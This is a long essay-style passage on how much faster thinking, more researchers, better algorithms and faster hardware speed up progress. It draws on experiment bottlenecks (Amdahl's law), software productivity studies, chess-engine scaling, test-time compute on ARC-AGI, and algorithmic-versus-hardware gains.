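Kasparov's victory over a team of thousands illustrates how little adding people can help. By Yudkowsky's rough count, the people who voted on a typical move had 10¹⁸ synapses between them, while Kasparov had 10¹⁴. But most of the voters were far weaker players, and Kasparov could read the team's discussion. Even if he hadn't been able to read it, his win would be better evidence that human minds are hard to combine than that speed is valuable.

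Yudkowsky similarly thinks that in science as a whole, an extra decade is worth much more than extra scientists. The world did not seem to him to change more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the number of scientists had grown enormously. He admits that he knows most fields only from a distance.

If he is right about the pattern, its cause matters for machines. Discoveries may depend on earlier ones, in which case a thousand copies of a machine researcher would achieve little more than one copy, while a single researcher a thousand times faster would achieve a great deal. Or people may be bad at working in large groups. Yudkowsky has wondered why a ten-person startup often seems about as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand, and he mostly blames the way people organise research. Machines might not share those problems, so if his explanation is right, both numbers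 and speed could help them more than human history suggests.

### How waiting limits the gain

Suppose a researcher's project takes 100 days, 90 spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for experiments. If she thinks ten times faster, the thinking takes 9 days and the project takes 19, so it finishes about 5.3 times sooner. If she thinks a thousand times faster, the thinking takes about two hours, but the project still takes just over 10 days. The wait for experiments limits the overall speedup to less than ten times, however fast she thinks.

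Let *f* be the fraction of the project's original time spent thinking, and let *s* be the factor by which thinking speeds up. The waiting still takes 1 − *f* of the original time and the thinking now takes *f*/*s*, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*). This formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

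| Fraction of the project that is thinking (*f*) | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Unlimited speed | 1,000 times faster, with half the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 | 19.6 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 | 167 |

The last column shows the effect of better judgement. A researcher who has it might choose her experiments so well that she needs only half as many. This would save her 5 days out of 100 at human speed, but 5 days out of 10 at a thousand times human speed, where the project would finish almost 20 times faster than the original. The same improvement therefore helps a fast mind much more than a slow one, because a fast mind spends nearly all of its time waiting.

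The formula leaves out two ways the researcher could save time. She could plan the next experiment while the current one runs. She could also spend several years of her own time designing each experiment, and might then need fewer of them. In that case speed would bring some of the benefit that the table attributes to better judgement.

Hutter considers what happens when a mind and its surroundings change speed separately. Speeding up only the surroundings has the same effect as slowing down the mind. The mind gets more information for each decision, but has less time to reason about it. In his example, an office worker whose colleagues respond very slowly would get more done if they became faster, though there must be a limit to how much information one person can use.

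A mind that speeds up while the world stays slow can think longer about everything it observes, but it observes less in each hour of its own time. If a researcher ran at a thousand times human speed and got one experimental result a week, she would wait about 19 subjective years between results. Her decisions would improve only until she had learned all she could from each result. If that took a subjective month, the rest of the 19 years would add almost nothing.

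### Can thinking replace experiments?

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that this limit arrives early. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that anyone who thinks cleverly enough about a problem can solve it. He thinks nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the existing literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a faster mind can't speed up a cell's metabolism. A computer could simulate a cell at high speed, but scientists would still have to check the simulation against real cells, which don't run any faster.

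Kelly accepts that a superhuman machine would speed up science and ask questions that no person would ask, but he objects to the idea that it would solve everything within days. He also suggests that thinking may be only a small part of science, a point he repeats in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium). If thinking took up a tenth of research time, unlimited thinking speed would shorten research by only 10 percent.

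That fraction varies widely between fields. In theoretical mathematics, almost all the work is thinking, so *f* is close to one and a mind a thousand times faster could produce proofs nearly a thousand times as quickly. Particle physicists have to wait for accelerators that take many years and billions of dollars to build, and Yudkowsky agrees that there is no obvious way to speed up particle physics by making human physicists think faster. He says astronomers who thought twice as fast would only be more frustrated by the shortage of telescope time.

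He also asks whether mathematics has advanced much faster than everything else people do, or at about the same pace. If waiting for experiments were what mainly held back the other sciences, we might expect mathematics to be far ahead of them. He does not answer, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since we have no common scale for comparing a proof with a vaccine.

Kelly also claims that even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a collider. This is much stronger than the claim about speed, and less plausible. Yudkowsky replies that smarter scientists might get more out of the data they already have, or ask better questions. He thinks people are very inefficient at drawing conclusions from evidence.

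In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei recalls that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but that it took another 25 years for anyone to realise it could edit genes. For much of that time, biologists seem to have lacked an idea rather than a measurement. A faster mind with the same habits of thought might have had the idea sooner, or might have overlooked it for even more subjective years.

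AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, gives some support to each side. Thinkism's opponents had mocked the idea that a machine could solve protein folding in a few hours of thought, but AlphaFold now makes such predictions quickly and well enough to have won its creators a Nobel Prize. But it learned from many thousands of protein structures that laboratories measured over several decades. Yudkowsky sets out an argument that tiny molecular machines would probably come soon after protein folding was solved by thought alone. They have not followed AlphaFold, although his argument concerns a superintelligence that could also do the rest of the design work.

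### Amodei's estimate for biology

Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes that we ask about "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task and how soon. He lists five things that can limit those returns:

- the speed of the outside world
- a shortage of data
- systems too chaotic for anyone to predict
- laws and human habits
- the laws of physics

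Like Kelly, he uses particle physics as his example of a field that lacks data. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by building a bigger accelerator sooner.

He is much more optimistic about biology. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that they could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. His reason is that a few discoveries about tools and methods, perhaps one a year, drive most progress in biology. The same people often make several, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long searches. Many of the projects behind these discoveries were also small and unfashionable, so a lack of money was probably not the main obstacle.

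Tenfold is also the maximum gain in the table for a field that is nine-tenths thinking, but Amodei reached his figure by judgement, not from a formula. The systems he describes are faster, smarter and more numerous than human biologists, so we can't tell from his estimate how much each advantage contributes.

He does not expect a hundredfold gain because scientists have to run experiments and build equipment, learn from the results and try again, and some of these rounds can't be skipped however clever the scientists are. He is very sceptical that biology could advance 100 years in a single year, but open to the idea that it could advance 1,000 years in 5 to 10. These views are consistent, even though both gains would be at least a hundredfold, if each line of research needs several years of experiments but thousands of lines can run at once. Extra researchers would then greatly increase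 the number of discoveries without making the first one come sooner.

Amodei and Yudkowsky disagree about serial depth, or how many discoveries must be made one after another. Amodei thinks many of biology's important discoveries, and perhaps most, don't depend on one another, in which case having many minds work in parallel should help a great deal. Neither has counted the chains of dependent discoveries in any field.

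Clinical trials show how better thinking can shorten the wait for results. Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, because researchers need a huge trial to detect a small benefit. Doubling a drug's effect typically cuts the number of patients needed to about a quarter. A mind that designed better drugs would therefore spend less time waiting, while one that only designed drugs faster would mainly lengthen the queue for trials. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which worked very well, in nine months, although Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

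### Would fast thinkers build faster tools?

Yudkowsky's first reply to the argument that experiments would hold back a fast mind is that most laboratories close at night so researchers can sleep. If equipment were the scarce resource, laboratories would keep it running overnight, as particle physicists and astronomers do. He concludes that in most fields researchers' thinking limits the pace of research.

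This is reasonable evidence about research at human speed, although some experiments run overnight unattended, and a laboratory might close at night because staff cost more than idle equipment. It is much weaker evidence about a mind a thousand times faster. A laboratory that opens for eight hours a day could at most triple its running time. If its instruments also sit idle for half the working day, they could do six times as much as they do now. A very fast researcher would soon use up that spare capacity and have to wait.

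His second reply is that she would then invest in better instruments. People have had little reason to build extremely fast laboratory robots, because slow human brains would still hold up the work. Once thinking is fast, a quicker robot becomes far more valuable. In the project that is nine-tenths thinking, a mind already running at a thousand times human speed would speed up the project by less than 1 percent if it became ten times faster. If it made its experiments ten times faster instead, the project would go from about 10 times its original pace to about 92 times.

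Yudkowsky acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee rapid progress, because building equipment takes much longer than rewriting a program. The delay could slow a self-improving machine, as delayed neutrons slowed the Chicago reactor. He still expects the wait to seem short to human observers. In his example, a fast machine waits twenty thousand subjective years for a delivery of proteins while four days pass for everyone else, which would require it to think almost two million times faster than a person.

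How long a fast thinker must wait depends on what it has to build. Yudkowsky mentions laboratories that make a protein to order within 72 hours. If an invention needed ten rounds of design and testing, each depending on the last, the deliveries would take up to a month. A particle collider can take ten years to build, so ten successive colliders would take a century. A fast thinker would therefore choose the quick route wherever one existed. Yudkowsky compares it to a whole civilization working at high speed in a box with a slow internet connection, rather than to a spirit trapped in a statue.

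### What has happened in software

Software is a useful test because programmers don't need colliders or cell cultures, and AI systems already write code much faster than people can. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised coding activity by 40 percent. Adding agents that write code alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent.

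Much less of this reached users. The number of projects rose by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Brian Eastwood reports that the researchers also found more new apps in four popular app stores, but no matching rise in downloads or reviews. They attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as testing and reviewing software and adapting it to what users want.

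If we treat the rise in coding activity as a 2.8-fold increase in speed, the bottleneck formula reproduces the 30 percent rise in releases when writing code makes up about 36 percent of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56 percent. The calculation is rough because developers can save changes more often without working faster. The researchers did not estimate how agents that work alone affect releases, since those agents can't release software themselves.

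Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible measure, the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of zero would mean that AI and human effort are needed in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine, while a high value would mean that either could largely replace the other. They estimate 0.25, so AI that wrote code faster could do little to make up for a shortage of human effort elsewhere.

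The bottleneck became obvious at a software firm whose chief technology officer told developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there and measured their output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague usually checks before they are added. By April 2026, the average had risen from 21 a month per active developer to 44.

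AI probably doesn't account for the whole increase. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI raised each developer's own output by 46 percent, but two other methods gave average gains of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. They think those methods understate an effect that grows with use. The developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

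The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. At least one person reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, while programs reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19 percent. Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of the changes. *Augmentation with Dilution* (2026), a study of open-source projects, also found that AI agents shifted work from writing code to reviewing it, but in that study the depth of review rose by 5.3 percent.

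The firm's response fits Yudkowsky's prediction that investment will flow to whatever holds the work back. It eased the bottleneck within a year, without building new factories. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes, which suggests that quality did not collapse, but this coarse measure would miss code that works today but is hard to maintain. The firm also had the unusual advantage of unlimited spending on AI tools, and the gain in its older code was small and uncertain.

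A better model might do more than a faster one if it made fewer mistakes for people to find. Hua (2026) tested this with a natural experiment in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. In June 2026, an American export control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 percentage points lower on a standard coding test. Hua compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 throughout, and estimated that access to the better model raised the share of pull requests accepted within a week by 1.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

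The test had little chance of finding a large benefit. Developers were already getting more than 90 percent of their pull requests accepted, and in a sample that Hua checked, developers had accepted 95 percent of the pull requests themselves. When Fable 5 returned, its former users named it in only about a quarter of their pull requests. They may also have given it harder tasks, so a better model could have done more valuable work without raising the acceptance rate.

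## Can more thinking time make up for a weaker program?

Researchers can change a chess program's speed without changing anything else about its situation, because the program never has to wait for a lab experiment or a code review. If two copies of a program play each other and one gets ten times as long for each move, that copy can take ten times as many steps, as if its computer were ten times as fast. Researchers can also measure how much extra time a weaker program needs to play as well as a better one.

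### How far ahead can a program look?

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A program that examines every possibility must consider 35 positions after one move, 1,225 after the opponent's reply, and about 1.5 million after four moves, counting each player's turn as one move. Suppose its computer has time for 1.5 million positions, enough to look four moves ahead. A computer a million times faster could examine 1.5 trillion, but looking eight moves ahead takes 2.25 trillion. The millionfold speed-up therefore adds slightly less than four moves. In general, a computer *s* times as fast can look ln(*s*)/ln(35) moves further ahead.

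A method called alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as this exhaustive search but examines fewer positions. Suppose the program has studied White's move A and found that White will end up a pawn ahead even if Black replies as well as possible. It then turns to move B, and the first reply it checks lets Black take White's queen for nothing. The program can drop B without checking the other 34 replies. One of them may be even better for Black, but B is already worse for White than A, so they can't change the decision.

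How much work this saves depends on the order in which the program checks the moves. If it had checked Black's harmless replies to B first, it would have taken longer to find the capture. With a perfect order, a four-move search only has to prove that White can get a certain result and can't get a better one. To prove that White can get it, the program needs one good move for White at each turn and all 35 of Black's replies, which makes 1 × 35 × 1 × 35 = 1,225 positions. To prove that White can't do better, it needs all 35 White moves at each turn and one good answer to each, which makes another 1,225. One position is in both sets, so the total is 2,449.

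| Moves ahead | Positions in a full search | Positions with perfect pruning | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 | about 600-fold |
| 8 | 2.25 trillion | 3 million | about 750,000-fold |
| 12 | 3.4 million trillion | 3.7 billion | about 900 million-fold |

With perfect pruning, the slow computer could look between seven and eight moves ahead, about as far as a computer a million times faster could look without pruning. If the faster computer also used pruning, it could look more than fifteen moves ahead. Pruning therefore doubles the number of extra moves gained from the speed-up, from about four to about eight.

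Modern programs reduce the work much further by searching unlikely moves only shallowly, although they sometimes miss a good move that way. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the developers of the leading chess program Stockfish, compares several versions searching from the opening position. Version 10 examined about 21 times as many positions as version 17 to look 30 moves ahead, and about 338 times as many to look 49 moves ahead. In the 30-move search, each further move multiplied version 17's work by only about 1.7 on average. At that rate, a millionfold speed-up would add about 26 moves. But each of them adds less than an extra move of exhaustive search would, because the program skips most of the possible lines of play.

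### What is a doubling of speed worth?

Looking further ahead raises a program's Elo rating only if it improves the program's results. *Useful data* reports an older test in which one copy of Stockfish had about a minute for the whole game and another had eight times as long. In 1,000 games, the copy with more time won 561, drew 434 and lost 5. This is a lead of 218 Elo points, or about 73 for each doubling of time. When the copy with less time started with ten seconds, the same eightfold advantage was worth about 393 points, or 131 per doubling.

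The gain shrinks further as thinking time grows. The blog post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes a long series of matches in which Stockfish 8 played a copy of itself that had half as much time. The author kept halving the time until the program examined only about 4,300 positions per move.

| Positions examined per move | Elo points lost over four halvings |
|---|---|
| from 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 97 |
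| from 1.1 million to 68,000 | 403 |
| from 68,000 to 4,300 | 899 |

A sixteenfold increase in speed therefore made victory almost certain at the bottom of this range, and gave an expected score of about 64 percent at the top. The individual steps are noisy because each was measured with only 100 to 1,000 games, and Stockfish's developers say that accurate comparisons between strong programs usually need tens of thousands. The overall pattern is much too large to be an accident of small samples. The point at which the gains shrink differs between programs. Houdini 3, an older program, kept gaining at least 70 points per doubling up to about four million positions per move, while Stockfish 8's gains fell below that at about one million.

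Extra time still helps the best chess programs in short games. In five-second games, Stockfish 7 gained about 38 points from 20 percent more time, and Stockfish 15 still gained about 25. Blass claims in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, a post on a chess programmers' forum, that a doubling of speed used to be worth about 70 points and is now worth almost nothing to the best programs. This is too strong for short games, but it may be closer to the truth for long games between top programs, where most games end in a draw and a program has little room to improve.

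These figures complicate the earlier result about pruning. With a better algorithm, a program gains more search depth from each increase in speed, but it also plays closer to perfectly, so the extra depth changes fewer results. Better algorithms can therefore make speed more or less valuable, depending on how much room for improvement is left. Chess has a highest possible level of play, but we don't know of a similar limit in science that researchers are close to.

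The Stockfish tests also compare higher speed with more processors. With a minute each, eight processors working together beat one processor by 179 points, about 82 percent of the 218 points that a single processor gained from having eight times as long. With 64 processors, the program had to examine about twice as many positions in total to match a single processor with the same total budget, though the loss was smaller in longer games. Yudkowsky's argument that speed is worth more than numbers holds here, but the advantage is modest because a search through thousands of continuations is fairly easy to divide among processors.

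### Old programs on new computers

A better program can make up for many years of slower hardware. In 1997 the supercomputer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang*, an earlier post from the same author as the Stockfish 8 experiment, estimated that a modern Stockfish could play at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994. Direct measurements of how many positions old processors could examine moved that date to 1997. Home computers running the programs of their own day reached this level only in about 2006, so better algorithms could have got them there roughly ten years earlier.

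*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, by the same author, reports the reverse experiment, in which an old program runs on a new computer. The first test used Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games to a modern Stockfish, so the size of the gap couldn't be measured. The next test compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, a good home processor had become about eight times as fast, but the old version needed about 32 times as much computing to match the new one.

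Making Stockfish 3 eight times faster raised its rating by 189 points. The author concluded that this closed 30 to 50 percent of the gap between the two versions, because one rating list put them 379 points apart and the developers' matches put them 631 apart. The 50 percent figure fits better with his other result, that five doublings of speed close the whole gap. Three doublings added 189 points, so five should add about 315 or less, which is much closer to 379 than to 631. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the figures might differ in games of tournament length.

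More recent measurements suggest that a weaker program may need a larger advantage in speed when both programs have longer to think. *Useful data* compares versions 14 and 17 by giving the older version more time until the two are equally strong. The older version needs about six times as long in ten-second games and about sixteen times as long in one-minute games. The figure of sixteen is an extrapolation, because the developers gave the older version at most eight times as long in the one-minute games. The results still suggest that the newer algorithm makes better use of additional time.

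Comparing programs by how much extra time the weaker one needs avoids some of the problems with rating points. In the minute games, the gap between the two versions was 164 points when games began from a position that favoured one side, and 72 when they began from a balanced position, where draws were more common. The older version needed roughly the same advantage in time to catch up in both cases.

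Some of Stockfish's largest improvements made it slower. Until 2020 it evaluated positions with hand-written rules. Its developers then added a small neural network, a program that learns from examples. The last version without the network examined 2.3 million positions per second on one processor, while a 2023 version with the network examined about 1.3 million on the same processor model. But version 12, the first release to use the network, was about 174 points stronger than version 11 in five-second games with equal time, although other changes contributed.

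Speed still mattered within the network. A move leaves most of the pieces where they were, so the program updates only the part of its calculation that has changed. When the developers switched this shortcut off, the program reached the same judgements at a little over half the speed, and it lost about 68 points. The extra speed helped because the judgements stayed the same, but even doubling the speed would not have made up for worse judgements.

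### Training or searching?

Programs that learn can also trade thinking time for training time. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this tradeoff in Hex, a game in which two players place pieces on a board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Jones used AlphaZero, an algorithm in which a neural network suggests promising moves and judges positions while a search explores where the moves lead. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training, and had them play one another.

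On the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much computing during training could replace about fifteen times as much during play. A hundred times as much training could therefore replace about 225 times as much computing during play. This trade-off held until the program no longer looked ahead at all. A weaker program can thus make up for less training by thinking longer. But as searches grew longer, each network improved slowly at first, then rapidly, and then levelled off, and a poorly trained network could level off well below perfect play.

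Jones was surprised that training could replace search so easily, because a search has to solve only one position, while training has to improve play in every position. But the training happens only once. Suppose a network's training took as much computing as a million moves of play. Ten times as much training would use another nine million moves' worth of computing and save fourteen-fifteenths of the computing on every later move, so the savings would equal the extra training after about 9.6 million moves. For a single hard problem, a longer search would take much less computing than more training.

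Jones also found that a program with twice as much computing as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. The result would be the same if each player drew one random number for each unit of computing it had, and the highest number won. If one player drew twenty numbers and the other drew ten, the first would hold the highest of the thirty two times out of three. Jones suggests that skill at Hex might amount to choosing the best from a pool of strategies whose size depends on the computing available, although he admits that the match could be a coincidence.

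Playing strength rose smoothly as the amount of computing increased, with no sudden jumps that might mark a new insight. Harder subjects may behave differently, because Hex has simple rules and his best programs could play perfectly on these small boards. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found a similar relation between computing and strength in the games Connect Four and Pentago.

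A larger network may judge each position better, but it also takes longer. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) suggests that the original AlphaZero could have become stronger with the same amount of training if its network had been up to a hundred times larger, provided that results from simpler games carry over to chess and Go. It adds that a smaller network may still be better when each move has a time limit. In that case, the best program has to balance how well it judges each position against how many positions it can judge.

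### Language models that think for longer

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers have trained recent models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a problem, and users can often adjust it with an "effort" setting, such as low, high or max.

An early demonstration used ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76 percent in late 2024 at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle, and 88 percent at $20,000. Spending a hundred times as much halved the error rate, from 24 percent to 12. By July 2026, OpenAI's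 GPT-5.6 was scoring above 90 percent at a cost per task that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls negligible.

Cost is an imperfect measure of thinking time, because the money can also pay for many separate attempts. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and a 99 percent chance in 44. If its chance on each attempt is 0.01 percent, it needs about 23,000 attempts to have a 90 percent chance. If it can't solve the problem at all, more attempts won't help.

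The model must also recognise the right answer when it finds it. A computer can check a checkmate in chess or a formal proof, but many questions have no such test. One substitute is to make many attempts and accept the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60 percent. Using more thinking time to make 101 independent attempts and take the majority answer then lowers the chance of being right from 40 percent to about 2 percent.

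Similar limits may affect systems that have a model revise its answers. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $2.20 per puzzle. A system that repeatedly refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54 percent at $30 per puzzle. The second system scored about 16 percentage points higher for about fourteen times the spending, though the two systems used different models.

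A newer model made a much larger difference. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5, released less than a year after Opus 4.5, scored 88.3 percent at high effort and 90.4 percent at max. On 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, max effort solved several that high effort missed, but it also missed some that high effort solved. On 400 of the easier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, high effort solved one more than max.

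Extra effort also brought only a small gain on a test of long professional tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6, and 1.7 points less at medium effort. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that scores typically level off as reasoning time increases.

Newer models can also do better without thinking for longer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol used about 15,000 output tokens per task at max effort, slightly fewer than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which used 16,000. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort while using fewer tokens. Tokens from different models don't represent equal amounts of computation, but these results are still evidence that newer models get more from each step.

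### A test that needs exploration

In puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees everything at once. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to try actions, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all of the games, but in early 2026 the best models scored below 1 percent.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reported results for one model at six effort settings and with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The costs are for the whole test.

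| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning effort helped a lot, except that low effort did worse than none. One guess is that a little reasoning lets the model settle on a wrong idea of the game but not test it. The highest setting was also the cheapest, probably because a model that thinks carefully before each action wastes fewer actions.

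With the Provider Adapter, every score was close to 100 percent, so effort made almost no difference. Astra scored far higher with it and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness at max effort. A better way of remembering what the model had already worked out raised scores more than any increase in effort did. Across all effort settings, the Provider Adapter runs were also about 3.7 times as fast, and they used 49 percent fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved.

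Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6, cost fairly similar amounts to test at max effort. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-3, and The Algorithmic Bridge puts the cost of that test at close to $20,000. Astra scored 62.7 percent for about $26,000 with the Standard harness. Even at low effort, Astra scored more than twice as high as GPT-5.6 did at max, although it cost more. GPT-5.6 had no higher effort setting that could have closed the gap.

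### Did the older models fail to reason?

The low scores led to a dispute over what the older models lacked. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined two models that scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent and found three common mistakes: they identified what an action did but drew the wrong general rule from it, mistook the game for a familiar one from their training, or passed a level without learning why their actions had worked. More time would do little for a player that keeps planning from a false rule, unless it uses some of that time to question the rule.

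OpenAI argued that the ARC-AGI-3 test made its models look worse. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that when the company kept GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning and condensed its long histories, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent with fewer tokens. A model that forgets its earlier reasoning has to work out the same things again, which wastes some of its thinking time. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, accepted general settings that any customer can use, but not harnesses built for this test. He admitted that different settings could make comparisons between companies less fair.

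Both sides seem partly right. The new memory settings tripled GPT-5.6's score, so its earlier result understated what it could do. But Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 under ARC Prize's Standard harness, so memory settings can't explain the whole gap between them.

The improvement may also be narrower than it looks. After Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a researcher named Ning compared it with earlier models on other puzzle games called Witness. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 also improved on these games, but by much less. Ning thought ARC-AGI-3 would attract the most training effort because it had become so prominent. Training a model on many similar games may improve its play without making it much better at unfamiliar problems.

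### When time becomes skill

An effort setting tests speed less directly than a chess clock does. Stockfish runs the same procedure for longer when it has more time, but a language model at higher effort may do different things, such as checking its work or abandoning a failed plan, which it had to learn in training. Astra, for example, kept track of the ARC-AGI-3 games in its own compact notation, with short codes for the positions of objects, the controls and the steps of a plan. A model that couldn't devise useful notes would have gained much less from the same number of extra steps.

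Training can also use computing time to make the program itself better. In AlphaZero, the network suggests moves, and a search examines where they lead and usually finds better ones. The network learns from games played with the help of the search, so the next version is more likely to suggest the better moves immediately. The search then improves on those suggestions, and the cycle repeats. A faster computer completes more of these cycles in a day, so it produces a network that plays better even on a slow computer.

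This works well in games because the final result shows which moves were good. A language model can learn in a similar way from mathematics problems with known answers or from programs that a computer can test. Learning this way is harder for a question such as which experiment to run next, because the answer may take years and nobody finds out what the other experiments would have shown.

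## How much computing progress came from algorithms and how much from hardware?

Researchers have compared the gains from better programs and better hardware on many tasks besides chess, again by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Suppose a task took 1,000 hours ten years ago and takes one hour now. If the old program takes 50 hours on the new computer, hardware made the task 20 times faster and the new program made it another 50 times faster, for a total of 20 × 50 = 1,000.

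In AI, researchers more often measure how much less computation a newer method needs to reach a given level of performance. They call this reduction a gain in algorithmic efficiency.

### Linear programming

Linear programming finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as how much of each product a factory should make with the machines and materials it has. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) dates the first solution by the standard method, the simplex algorithm, to 1947. The problem had 77 quantities to choose and 9 limits, and solving it took 120 person-days.

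The best-known comparison of algorithms with hardware uses a production-planning problem with about 1.6 million quantities and 400,000 limits. *Algorithms vs Moore's Law* (Cook, 2015) quotes an American federal report which found that the problem could be solved in about a minute in 2003, roughly 43 million times faster than in 1988. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. Slides from Gurobi (2017), which sells software for such problems, show that the algorithms had improved 480-fold by 1997 and another 90-fold by 2003. These figures imply that the 1988 software would have needed about 30 days on the 2003 computer and about 82 years on a 1988 computer.

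This is only one problem, and people may remember it because the gain was so large. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) reports average gains over a later period. Computers became about 20 times faster, while algorithms improved about ninefold for linear programming and fiftyfold for a harder version in which some quantities, such as the number of trucks, must be whole numbers. Hardware therefore contributed more than algorithms to linear programming, but less to the harder version. According to Gurobi's slides, linear-programming algorithms had made little progress since 2004, so a field can improve enormously for fifteen years and then slow down.

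The averages also leave out some of the most important gains. Current programs can solve in seconds many problems that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time. Nobody can calculate a speed-up for these problems, because that requires the old program's running time and the old program never finishes.

### How typical is linear programming?

Katja Grace (2013) looked at a wider range of tasks in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It covered logic puzzles, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. She estimated that gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. In chess, Go and the physics simulations, algorithms and hardware each accounted for roughly half of the progress.

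Grace's results also show that measured progress depends on the choice of examples. Programs that solve logic puzzles improved by only 5 to 15 percent a year in competitions, but surveys that chose their problems afterwards showed much faster progress. She therefore trusts competitions more and considers many of the other estimates optimistic. She adds that easily measured abilities may improve faster than vaguer ones that people care about more.

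In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) made a more systematic comparison. They searched more than 1,100 research papers for algorithms that reduced the worst-case number of steps needed to solve 113 important textbook problems, such as sorting a list. For about half of the problems, algorithms had improved little or not at all. For 14 percent, they had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, because the number of steps used to grow exponentially with the size of the problem and now grows much more slowly.

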